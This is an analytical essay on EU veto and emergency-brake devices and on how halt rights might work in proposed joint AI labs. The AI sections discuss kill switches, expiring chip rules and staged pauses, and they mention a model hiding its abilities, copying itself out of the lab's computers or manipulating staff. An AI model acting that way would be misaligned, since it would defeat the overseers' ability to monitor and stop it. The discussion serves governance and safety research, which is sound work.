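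The settlement also gave national parliaments a "red card". If parliaments holding more than 55% of the parliamentary votes objected within 12 weeks that a proposal covered a matter the EU should leave to its members, the Council would drop it unless it was amended to meet their concerns. Reaching that threshold required parliaments from at least 16 states, whereas 13 governments could already block a proposal in the Council. The card would therefore have mattered mainly when parliaments opposed a law that their own governments supported.

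### Why the settlement lapsed

These arrangements could take effect only after the British government notified the Council's secretary-general that the country had decided to remain in the EU. The leaders agreed that the arrangements would cease to exist if voters chose to leave, which they did on 23 June 2016. The Commission was due to propose the legislation for the benefits safeguard only after the settlement took effect, so it never did. The safeguard would have been open to all member states, so the others lost it too.

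Britain registered the leaders' decision with the United Nations on 24 February. The register's entry for the European Council's *Decision of the Heads of State or Government* (2016) gives 19 February as the date of entry into force, but under the decision's terms, its effect still depended on the referendum.

### Would it have reduced migration?

On the night of the deal, Cameron promised "no more something for nothing" (UK government, *PM statement following European Council meeting*, 2016). His government said the new rules would reduce the "unnatural draw" of British benefits and help lower immigration. It had estimated that between 37% and 45% of recent arrivals from the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbouring countries) lived in households that claimed benefits or tax credits.

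That estimate greatly overstated how many people the safeguard would affect. The Migration Observatory notes that it included out-of-work benefits and counted children as recipients. Using other data, the Observatory estimates that 10–20% of recently arrived EU adults received tax credits in early 2014. About 15% lived alone or only with other recent arrivals and were therefore likely to face restrictions.

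These adults formed about 61,000 family units. If each received £5,900 a year, the average for families with a recently arrived adult, stopping all their tax credits would have saved about £360 million a year. That is a little over 1% of what Britain spent on tax credits, and gradual access would have reduced the saving.

The likely effect on migration was also small. NIESR found no evidence that benefits were a significant reason for coming to Britain, and noted that few people in the countries of origin knew about them. Migration Watch UK's *'Emergency brake' will have little or no effect* (2016), from a group that campaigns for lower immigration, reached a similar conclusion. Half of those who had arrived in the previous four years were single and another quarter were couples without children, so most had little or no benefit to lose. A planned rise in the minimum wage to about £9 an hour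 would have reduced many entitlements anyway. The single worker in the example would no longer have qualified for tax credits, and the family's credits would have fallen to £4,031.

Sir Stephen Nickell of the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's budget watchdog, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that tighter benefit rules would have "not much" effect on migration. He admitted he had not studied the question, and added that people are generally more likely to move when the difference in income is larger. A parent facing a 32% loss might well have stayed in their home country or come without the family, but too few people were in that position to change total migration much.

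The brake looks better as a diplomatic concession. According to IPPR's *Statement on EU deal* (2016), the other governments had been hostile to any discrimination between EU workers, yet they agreed to support a law that would allow it for years. Christina Boswell of the University of Edinburgh reported an emerging consensus that the benefits deal was largely symbolic. That is a fair judgment of its effect on migration, but it overlooks how much some low-paid families would have lost.

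Cameron needed the concession to persuade voters, but most doubted it would work. In a Survation poll taken the day after the deal, 60% expected the brake not to reduce migration and only 26% expected that it would (What UK Thinks, *Do you think an “emergency brake” on migrants’ in-work benefits*, 2016).

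## Why the Council seldom outvotes a determined member

Even governments with a reputation for obstruction vote for most EU laws. Before Britain left the EU in 2020, it had been in the minority in the Council more often than any other member. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024) reports that the other governments outvoted it 167 times between December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, and its departure, but that was only 16% of the public votes in those years. France was in the minority just five times in almost 14 years.

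### The voting record

Von Ondarza and Stürzer examined more than 1,300 public votes up to September 2023. In almost 83% of them, no state voted against, though some may have abstained; the study calls this the consensus rate. Every state voted in favour in 64%.

The rate varies by subject:

| Policy field | Consensus rate before Brexit | Consensus rate from Brexit to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
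| Institutional affairs | 67% | 100% |
| Finance | 85% | 93% |
| Transport | Slightly lower than 81% | 81% |
| Justice and home affairs, including asylum | 80% | 70% |
| Social policy | Slightly lower than 67% | 67% |
| Environment | 70% | 58% |

The overall level of open contestation was similar in earlier years. *Voting in the Council of the European Union* (Van Aken, 2012) found that governments openly contested about 20% of the legislative acts adopted between 1995 and 2010.

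Consensus has weakened recently. *A year of Council votes* (von Ondarza, 2026) counts 97 public votes from July 2025 to July 2026. Of these, 52 were unanimous, 19 had abstentions but no votes against, and 26 had at least one vote against. That is a consensus rate of 73%, compared with 90% in some earlier years. Hungary was in the minority 14 times and Germany seven. In October 2026, governments voted against in only two of 16 public votes, and Germany and Spain were outvoted (von Ondarza, *EU Analytics*, 2026).

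*EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, by the consultancy EUmatrix, reports a similar decline in the share of decisions that were unanimous, from more than 70% between 2020 and 2022 to less than 60% by early 2025. EUmatrix thinks the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine had made agreement easier, and that ordinary legislation then brought the old divisions back.

### What the figures leave out

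Haege points out in *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations* that the Council takes a formal vote only when it is sure of a positive result. A proposal that meets a blocking minority usually remains pending, so the opposition to it never appears in the voting statistics. Haege is using internal Council documents on proposals from 2004 to 2025 to find out how often this happens.

The Council also does not publish many of its votes. *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, by Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, reports that the Council has to publish votes on laws but keeps most others secret, including those on sanctions and on its negotiating position for a law. Von Ondarza's figures for 2025–26 appear to exclude the most bitterly contested decision of the year, on the Mercosur agreement in January 2026. He lists Ireland among four states that were never in the minority, although Ireland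 opposed the agreement.

Ministers sometimes hide their dissent as well. Van Aken explains that a government that openly opposes a proposal may lose its influence over the text. It may also annoy the country holding the presidency, which wants to finish as many laws as it can in six months and may later obstruct the objector's own plans. A minister who has already lost the argument may decide that voting against the proposal is not worth these risks.

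Recorded dissent can also exaggerate disagreement. Austria abstained 12 times in 2025–26, and von Ondarza attributes this to fights within its governing coalition. A minister can also vote against a law that will pass anyway in order to tell voters that the government resisted.

### Five explanations for consensus

In *Not dead yet*, Reestman and Beukers emphasise the fear of a veto. A majority may hold back because the objector could find allies who refuse to vote, or could refuse to carry out the decision. If this fear produced most of the consensus, governments would hold back on subjects that a member called vital and vote freely on routine ones. They should also have become bolder after Britain left, because the remaining supporters of the Luxembourg veto can no longer block a decision by themselves. But the consensus rate rose from 82% before Brexit to 85% afterwards. This doesn't refute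 the theory, since Britain had been the most frequent dissenter.

A minister who expects to be outvoted can often get an amendment by settling early, but will get nothing by holding out until the vote. Opponents should therefore give way sooner under majority rule than under unanimity, and Golub's work on the speed of decisions suggests they did. Governments in the majority can also show restraint because they fear being outvoted themselves on later decisions, as France's partners did after 1966. This restraint gives less protection to a government that is almost always in the minority, because the others seldom need its support in return. Britain's and Hungary's records fit that prediction, but these two governments may simply have disagreed with the others more often.

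In vote trading, a government accepts a law it dislikes in return for support on one it wants. If governments trade votes, ministers should find it easier to agree when they have several proposals before them and care about different ones than when they consider a single measure on its own.

Other researchers emphasize norms among the ambassadors in Coreper, who negotiate with each other every week and come to see accommodating a colleague as part of the job. If these norms were strong, consensus would be about equally common across subjects and voting rules, and new members would need time to learn the norms.

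A united Council may also win more concessions from the European Parliament, which cannot then exploit divisions between governments. If so, ministers would agree more often on laws that need Parliament's approval than on those where it only gives an opinion.

### A test on 48 proposals

König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, compared what governments wanted with how they voted. They used a set of 66 controversial Commission proposals from around 1999 to 2001, when the EU had 15 members. For each disputed issue, experts on the negotiation had placed every government's position on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much the government cared about the issue. König and Junge dropped 18 proposals that lacked a position for the existing law, and filled in missing government positions statistically.

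Their model assumes that a government votes for a proposal if it is closer to the government's ideal than the existing law is. Suppose the existing law is at 0, the proposal at 60 and the government's ideal at 20. The proposal is 40 points from the ideal and the existing law only 20, so the model predicts a vote against. For a proposal with several issues, the model combines the distances and gives more weight to the issues the government cares about.

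| Voting rule and role of Parliament | Votes | Predicted votes against | Actual votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority, Parliament gives an opinion | 270 | 97 | 10 |
| Qualified majority, Parliament must agree | 210 | 32 | 4 |
| Unanimity, Parliament gives an opinion | 165 | 28 | 0 |
| Unanimity, Parliament must agree | 75 | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 720 | 176 | 14 |

One of the 720 actual votes is missing from the record. The model was right in 76% of cases, while simply predicting that every government would always vote in favour would have been right in 98%. The model's result is therefore less striking than König and Junge consider it.

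The pattern of errors implies that the model correctly predicted ten of the 14 votes against. Governments it predicted would object were about eight times as likely to vote against as the others, so their preferences did matter. But 94% of the predicted objectors did not vote against.

All 48 proposals in the final sample passed, so it could not contain a successful veto. This helps explain the unanimity cases, which seem the most puzzling because any one of the 47 predicted votes against would have killed a proposal. It also weakens König and Junge's argument against norms. They say a strong norm would hardly produce different levels of opposition under different voting rules, but opposition under unanimity had to be zero in this sample. The bias may not be large, because only one of the original 66 proposals had failed.

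The same figures offer a rough test of the theory about Parliament, and they do not support it once predicted opposition is taken into account. Under majority rule, governments cast 3.7% of their votes against when Parliament gave only an opinion and 1.9% when it had to agree. But the model predicted far more opposition in the first group. Actual votes against were about 10% of the predicted number in the first group and 13% in the second.

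König and Junge favour two explanations. The first is that the Commission tends to propose what most governments already want. Where the experts gave positions for both a government and the existing law, the government wanted more European integration in 64% of cases, wanted to keep the existing law in 28% and wanted less integration in 8%. The second is that governments can then settle the remaining disputes by trading votes.

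Suppose the government in the earlier example cares equally about a second proposal. The existing law is at 0, the proposal at 70 and the government's ideal at 90. It loses 20 points if the first proposal passes but gains 70 from the second, so it would accept both as a package.

König and Junge tested how easily such packages could work by linking up to ten proposals from the same policy field or the same period. They drew 1,000 random combinations for each package size. Predicted support rose quickly when they linked only a few proposals. Support stayed roughly flat when they replaced the real preferences with random ones, so larger packages do not automatically create agreement.

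König and Junge also checked whether governments agreed most in the fields where trading looked easiest. The two most promising fields, economic and financial affairs and general affairs, had no votes against. But justice and home affairs also had none, even though the model predicted that trading would be hardest there. Agriculture had a smaller share of votes against than fisheries or the internal market, although trading looked harder in agriculture. These rankings are weak evidence because there were only 14 votes against in total. König and Junge did not observe any trades, and they acknowledge that they have shown only that the conditions for trading existed.

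Van Aken's study covers a longer period and adds interviews with officials in the Council's secretariat and the national delegations. He found that open opposition stayed stable overall between 1995 and 2010, although the EU grew from 15 to 27 members. Most of the countries that joined from 2004 entered what he calls the "silent majority", which seldom contests decisions. If consensus depended on habits that take years to learn, it should have weakened when ten countries joined at once. But the newcomers may have learned quickly or had their own reasons to go along.

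Early bargaining and the Commission's choice of proposals probably explain much of the consensus, and vote trading plausibly adds to it. All three reduce the number of governments that still object when the Council votes. They are less effective with a government that no concession will win over, and the Council faced several such governments in September 2015.

### The 2015 decision on refugees

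That summer, large numbers of refugees were arriving in Italy and Greece. On 14 September the Council agreed to move 40,000 asylum seekers from these countries to other member states, relying on voluntary pledges. The Commission wanted to move another 120,000 and give each participating state a compulsory share. The treaty article on migration emergencies allowed the Council to decide this by qualified majority.

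Hungary and Slovakia tried to move the dispute to the European Council, where they could have blocked agreement. Robert Fico, the Slovak prime minister, argued that on such a sensitive matter "it is definitely a summit that should decide". The two countries had no emergency brake that would have let them insist on a summit. The interior ministers voted on 22 September. Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia opposed the decision and Finland abstained, but together the five had only about a tenth of the EU's population, too little to block it.

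None of them invoked the Luxembourg compromise. Reestman and Beukers suggest that the eastern members had joined too late for it to be part of their political thinking.

Jean Asselborn, the Luxembourg minister who chaired the meeting, said he was convinced the outvoted states would carry out the decision. Fico promised that compulsory quotas would not apply on Slovak territory while he was prime minister. The Czech interior minister, Milan Chovanec, predicted everyone would soon see that "the emperor has no clothes". In Hungary, Orbán held a referendum on the quotas in October 2016. Almost everyone who cast a valid vote rejected them, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

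By the time the two schemes ended, member states had taken in about 35,000 of the planned 160,000 people. Hungary took nobody, Czechia 12 people and Slovakia 16. Romania, which had also voted against, took about 700. Finland took nearly 2,000.

Poland had voted for the decision, but a new government came to power that autumn and took nobody. France, another supporter, took about 5,000 people, roughly a quarter of its share. Reestman and Beukers also mention a practical problem, the failure of the "hotspots", centres where officials were supposed to register new arrivals. In 2016 the Council also let states use 54,000 of the places for Syrians from Turkey instead.

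Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. They argued, among other things, that the heads of government had earlier promised to distribute refugees by consensus. The Court dismissed both cases in September 2017, in *Slovakia and Hungary v Council*. It held that the European Council cannot change a voting rule in the treaties. It also said that the low number of relocations did not make the decision unlawful, since the Council could not have foreseen that some states would fail to cooperate.

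In April 2020 the Court ruled that Poland, Hungary and Czechia had failed to meet their obligations. Poland and Hungary had argued that they were protecting public order and internal security. The Court replied that a state could refuse a particular person on those grounds after examining the case, but could not use them to suspend the whole scheme. The scheme had ended more than two years earlier, and the judgment did not impose a fine or lead to any refugees being relocated.

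### Can a majority impose a decision?

Before either judgment, Reestman and Beukers had concluded that the EU cannot override a government unwilling to carry out a decision. Some leaders reached the same conclusion. In September 2016 Charles Michel, the Belgian prime minister, said it was impossible to impose a decision on a leader who could not defend it in parliament.

The relocation scheme supports only part of this claim. Hungary and Slovakia defied the majority, and a court ruling in the majority's favour came too late to help. But Poland voted for the scheme and then refused to take part, while Romania and Finland took part without having voted for it. A unanimous vote would not have bound the next Polish government any more. The willingness of the government in office to receive people mattered most, and even some willing governments were slow.

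Outvoted governments also apply many decisions without open resistance. Britain, for example, accepted the farm prices of 1982 within weeks. Reestman and Beukers themselves say that the system works well as long as governments are willing to defend decisions they voted against. Voting records cannot prove that outvoted governments later applied each law properly, but open refusal on the scale of 2015 is unusual.

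Most EU laws are also easier to enforce than a refugee quota. A company or citizen can rely on a regulation in a national court even if their government voted against it. French customs officers have to apply the Mercosur tariffs whatever France's ministers think of them. The refugee quota required national officials to accept people one by one, and an asylum seeker in Greece had little chance of forcing Slovakia to accept them.

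In 2024 the Council again outvoted opponents on asylum, adopting a broad reform of the asylum system against the votes of Hungary and Poland. Von Ondarza and Stürzer describe how Orbán and the Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, had repeatedly tried to take the reform to the European Council, which the other governments refused to do. The reform let states pay or send practical help instead of taking people in, so the majority no longer depended on the objectors to do what they had refused to do in 2015.

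The EU can also fine members that defy its rulings. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began deducting the money from the country's EU funds, but Orbán's government still kept the policy.

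## Halt rights in proposals for a joint AI lab

The refugee dispute was about whether a majority could make an unwilling government act. Governments that shared an AI lab would also face the question of whether one or a few of them could make the others stop.

No joint AI lab is operating yet, but one is planned. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French presidency. They plan to create a research lab by combining public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and says the lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. The lab will be non-profit,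 and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). It is not yet clear whether any of the seven governments could stop the lab's work.

Researchers have proposed more detailed rules for joint projects, and these often treat training and deployment differently. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Deployment means using a trained model, either in public or inside the lab. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that the United States and its allies jointly carry out the largest training runs, and noted that the most capable systems take months to train. A government that learned of a danger halfway through a run would therefore need a way to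 stop it.

### Forethought's design

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a research note published by Forethought in January 2026, sets out an unusually concrete design and includes a draft treaty. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The author expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to show who could stop what.

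The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share secret intelligence, and the other four are essential to producing advanced chips. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, so a halt at the lab would stop most frontier development in their countries.

Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy another 23%, though companies would get no votes. The project would reserve the last 10% for countries that respect its limits on training.

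Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Any four founders can therefore block a major decision, however little they own. For example, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand could block one that all the others supported. The United States could also block one by itself, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes.

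The draft treaty leaves out the founders' separate vote and requires only two-thirds of the votes by ownership. If only the founders had votes at first, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 percentage points that carried votes, or about 78%, and could pass major decisions alone. If the total included shares that nobody could yet vote, the United States would need almost all of the other founders' 15 points to reach two-thirds. The allies can be sure of being able to block a decision only if the treaty restores the founders' separate vote.

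Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the parameters that make up the finished model) and choosing the company that develops it. Training is not listed as one, so the United States could start or continue a training run with only its own votes.

Under Forethought's proposal, half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought includes the switches in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI, but they would also give the other founders a direct way to stop an ordinary training run.

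On the plainest reading, one founder could use the switches alone. New Zealand, with perhaps 2% of the votes, could then stop a run that the other eight wanted to continue. The draft treaty does not mention the switches, so it has no rule on what would justify using one or who could turn the computers back on. If restarting them were an ordinary decision, the United States could order it immediately. It would also physically control half the computers and would be best placed to disable the switches there.

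Forethought's second safeguard is to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, if this is technically feasible. Six founders would have to agree to unlock them, so four could prevent everyone from using a stored model, including as the starting point for more training. The safeguard would probably be less useful against a training run in progress, because training requires access to the weights.

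| Activity | Who could stop it under Forethought's design |
|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The United States, by vote |
| Continuing a training run | The United States, by vote; apparently any founder, with a switch |
| Unlocking a stored model | Any four founders |
| Deploying a model or releasing its weights | The United States; any four founders; other countries with more than a third of the votes |

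The allies might also influence training through a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for developing more capable models. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt one. If the policy required a pause whenever tests revealed certain dangers, the allies could insist on the pause without using a switch. But the United States might be able to adopt a policy alone, depending on how the project counted the votes.

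Leaving out training is consistent with the plan's overall aim. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving other countries influence over only a few decisions makes the project more feasible and less likely to get bogged down in bureaucracy. Another note in the series proposes a halt that no member would have to request. When AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft a treaty, so the pause would probably help only if governments already had drafts ready.

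### Rules that expire unless states renew them

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that would stop unless governments allowed them to continue, whereas a kill switch stops computers that would otherwise keep running. The chips would run under rules signed by a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. Every approver would have to sign any new rules, so each could veto a change. The rules would expire after a set period, for example three months, and chips without new ones would lock down.

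With only these provisions, any approver could stop AI work everywhere by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

Suppose there are three approvers and the rules expire on 31 March. One approver wants to ban a kind of training it considers dangerous, and the other two refuse. If a majority could not extend the rules, the first approver could withhold its signature, and every chip would lock down on 31 March. With a majority extension, the other two could renew the old rules and the training would continue. The extension removes a single approver's halt right, although any two could still stop everything.

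The worried approver also has little hope of tightening the rules. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that when everyone has to agree on a new restriction, the approver most willing to take risks determines how strict the system can be. A veto over new rules therefore protects a state that wants to go ahead, while a veto over continued operation protects one that wants to stop.

Choosing how many signatures an extension needs is difficult. If one were enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If the number were too high, a small group could demand concessions in return for its consent. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical checks against secret extensions, but these would not stop a group from openly refusing to sign.

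Expiry could be less drastic if the chips returned to a restrictive "baseline" set of rules instead of locking down. The baseline would still allow small computations and perhaps most uses outside AI research. A hospital could then keep using an AI system while its government argued with the others about training a more powerful one. Shutting down a whole data centre with Forethought's switch might stop the hospital's system as well as the training. But Aarne and Petrie warn that the baseline would be technically very hard to include in early versions of the chips.

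They also consider weighted voting without a veto for each approver. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules, because the others could otherwise restrict a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses. But states might accept the risk of being outvoted if they did not know whether they would later be in the majority.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose giving halt rights to only two countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to prevent anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would ban the largest training runs and put medium-sized ones under international control, but it would not create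 a joint lab.

The agreement measures a training run by the number of calculations it uses. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, a limit slightly below what developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing before it began, and either country could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. A run of 10²² calculations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

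A single country has less power once a run has started. An international technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. But the United States and China would each have a veto over the body's decisions, which, read literally, would let either of them cancel the pause. A government with doubts would be safer refusing permission before the run starts.

The same problem affects emergency changes to the limits. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either country could therefore end a new restriction by withholding its approval.

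Other countries could join the agreement without getting any of these powers. Scher and colleagues argue that the two leading AI powers are indispensable and that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few states have to consent. The council that supervises it could admit more members later. Until then, a British or Indian government that feared a particular run would have to persuade the United States or China to block it.

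### Pausing a run within minutes

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out procedures for a project that the United States government runs alone. They are still relevant to a joint lab because they specify who may stop a run, for how long, and who may restart it.

Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have the run halted at once. The request would go to one designated person, who would carry it out without needing anyone else's permission. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could order a halt through the same person, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

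Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The staff member might have to give the project's compliance and risk teams a written justification within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case could go to the project's board and a senior government official a few hours later. The board would make the final decision.

Restarting a training run would be harder than stopping it. The technical staff would have to present evidence that the run was acceptably safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority of the board to resume training. If that meant two-thirds of a nine-member board, four members could keep the run stopped. The board would also need a supermajority to approve starting a run, moving to the next stage of training, or any use of the finished model inside the project.

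One of Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents is the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line. The comparison fits the first hour well, because someone close to the work may notice a fault before the managers do. It is weaker for the later stages, since experts can usually settle whether a car part is defective but disagree widely about the risks of advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could use the rule for sabotage by pretending to be worried about safety, but expects the need for senior approval after the first hour to limit the damage.

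A joint lab could give its member governments a similar power to order a short halt. Deciding who sits on the board would be harder, because members appointed by governments might vote on national interests as well as on the technical evidence.

### New calls for a pause in 2026

Governments and AI companies have begun to support some form of international control but have not agreed on a halt right. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs publicly asked for an international way to control the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September that evaluators should work inside the labs and that developers should coordinate checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day.

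Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A body that only tested models could warn governments about a dangerous run but would need further powers to stop it.

The campaign group PauseAI wants a global treaty and an international agency. Its proposal, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto deployment. Like Forethought's rule for major decisions, this gives power over the use of a finished model to a minority.

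*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) makes a more general argument for binding vetoes, comparing controls on nuclear technology, medical research and exports. It concludes that a veto should apply at a specific decision point, just as nuclear controls restrict uranium enrichment but not the study of uranium's chemistry. The start of a training run is a suitable point because it requires a deliberate decision and a lot of visible equipment. A danger that emerges during the run is harder to handle with a veto at the start, unless the lab has to seek permission again at set stages.

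### Should one member be able to stop a run?

The most ambitious argument for giving every major participant a halt right is based on consent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a veto over the whole industry might be desirable, because AI development could have "global and potentially existential implications for humanity". If a mistake in one country could kill people everywhere, a majority of governments may not be entitled to accept that risk for the others.

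This argument is hard to limit to a small group of members. Forethought admits that its nine founders are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's people. If shared danger creates a right to refuse, people in Brazil or Nigeria have as good a claim as people in New Zealand. But each additional government with a halt right makes it more likely that one will use it for reasons unrelated to the danger.

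A narrower but more practical reason for a single-member switch is to check the host country. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have most of the votes, half the computers and probably the companies doing the work. Its allies could not rely on winning a vote if it decided to keep AGI for itself. A switch that needed four founders would give some protection, but they might not agree in time. The case for a single-member switch is therefore stronger only if the project is seized suddenly, because delay could then make any later objection useless.

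Aarne and Petrie, however, warn that an approver could use the threat of a shutdown to extract excessive concessions. The danger would be greatest if the approver had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to renew the rules, disable everyone else's chips and continue alone. Aarne and Petrie add that the same threat could do good if a group of states used it to demand greater safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. Whether such a threat is blackmail or legitimate bargaining depends largely on the demand, and none of these proposals has a reliable way to tell the two apart.

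The lab could also lose its lead during a halt. PauseAI does not expect countries or companies to pause for long if their competitors continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint lab without China could therefore lose its whole lead through one long halt or several short ones.

Forethought proposes that the project first get far enough ahead that its members could slow down at crucial moments. It would do this by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. But larger runs would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for more control over how it is developed. For a government that mainly wants more time to make AI safe, this could be a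 bad trade.

Halt rights also affect which states would join. Aarne and Petrie think major states would probably refuse an arrangement that could keep them out of frontier AI research indefinitely. Smaller states may see little reason to cooperate if only powerful states can approve the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a group of smaller states act as one approver, which would give them a collective veto without adding dozens of individual ones.

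Forethought's plan is less consistent. It lets the United States outvote the allies on individual training runs, which makes the project easier for Washington to accept, but gives each allied leader access to a switch that could stop one. An American government that refused to let its allies block a run by vote would probably object even more to the switch. The allies would have some leverage, since Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. They might have more success asking for a switch that needed several founders to use it and worked only for a limited time.

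## Where the EU devices fail as models for halting AI training

The EU designed its devices for draft laws, and they depend on conditions that a joint AI lab may not share. This may limit their value as models even for a switch for halting training that looks a lot like an EU brake, such as one that several founders had to use together and that worked only for a limited time. Most of the comparisons below are inferences from the EU's rules and record, not published findings, and the worked examples use invented dates.

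### A training run does not wait for a decision

When a minister pulls the emergency brake on a draft social security law, the existing law stays in force, and the draft fails if EU leaders do nothing. A training run, by contrast, continues once started until it finishes or someone stops it, so inaction favours the governments that want to go on.

Suppose Forethought's nine-founder lab starts a 100-day training run on 1 March 2027, due to finish on 8 June. On 10 April, after 40 days, tests suggest the model is hiding some of its abilities. One founder invokes a clause copied from the Lisbon Treaty, which suspends the procedure for four months, until 10 August.

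If the clause suspends only new decisions, the training continues and ends nine weeks before the leaders' deadline. The objector could still delay the model's deployment, which might be enough if the main danger was public misuse but would be too late if the danger arose during training. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough model might copy itself out of the lab's computers or manipulate the staff before its training ended.

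A longer run would leave more time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the same objection came 40 days into a 270-day run, the four months would end with 108 days of training left. The leaders could still stop the run, but the model would have kept training throughout their discussions.

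### What four months of idle computers would cost

If the clause stopped the computers instead, they would stand idle for 122 days and the run would finish on 8 October. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt US data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and operate, or $23 million a day. The biggest sites are already about that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists two at about 1,037 and 946 megawatts.

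Idling the site would save little money on electricity. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year. Even if the idle site used no power, the lab would lose about $21.7 million a day, or $2.6 billion over the four months. The four-month loss would be about $2.1 billion if the chips lasted seven years and $4.1 billion if they lasted three.

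The lab would have spent most of this money before the run began, since Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The loss is mainly the value of unused computing time, not counting any revenue or technical lead that the lab loses by finishing late.

The loss would be much smaller if the lab could use the computers for something else. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that AI companies also need computing power for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Stopping one run could therefore leave most of a lab's research going. That would satisfy a government that feared one particular model, but one that feared the pace of progress would want to stop the experiments too, and would have to persuade the others to accept the full loss.

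Nobody bears a comparable cost when a minister suspends a draft directive, but a lab would have to decide who pays for a halt. If the objector had to pay, New Zealand could hardly afford to use its right to halt training. If the members split the loss in proportion to the ownership shares Forethought proposes, the United States would pay about $1.4 billion, possibly for a halt it had opposed.

### Making a stop the default

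A lab could reverse the default by requiring fresh approval at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests votes before pre-training (the first phase, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data), after pre-training, before the lab uses the model internally, and whenever it gives the model more access or computing power. Each time, the technical staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If the board could not reach a supermajority, the project would stay where it was.

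This plan has no vote during pre-training, when the founder in the example objects. A permission that expires would fill the gap, but it has to expire quickly, because the three-month period that Aarne and Petrie use as an example for their chips would cover 92 of the 100 days.

The table assumes that the founder objects on 10 April and that pre-training takes the first 80 days.

| Rule | When the run would stop | Days of training completed |
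|---|---|---|
| Four-month suspension of new decisions | It would not stop | 100 |
| Four-month suspension of the run | 10 April | 40 |
| Permission lasting 20 days | After 29 April, unless renewed | 60 |
| Fresh approval after pre-training | After 19 May, unless approved | 80 |
| Permission lasting three months | After 31 May, unless renewed | 92 |

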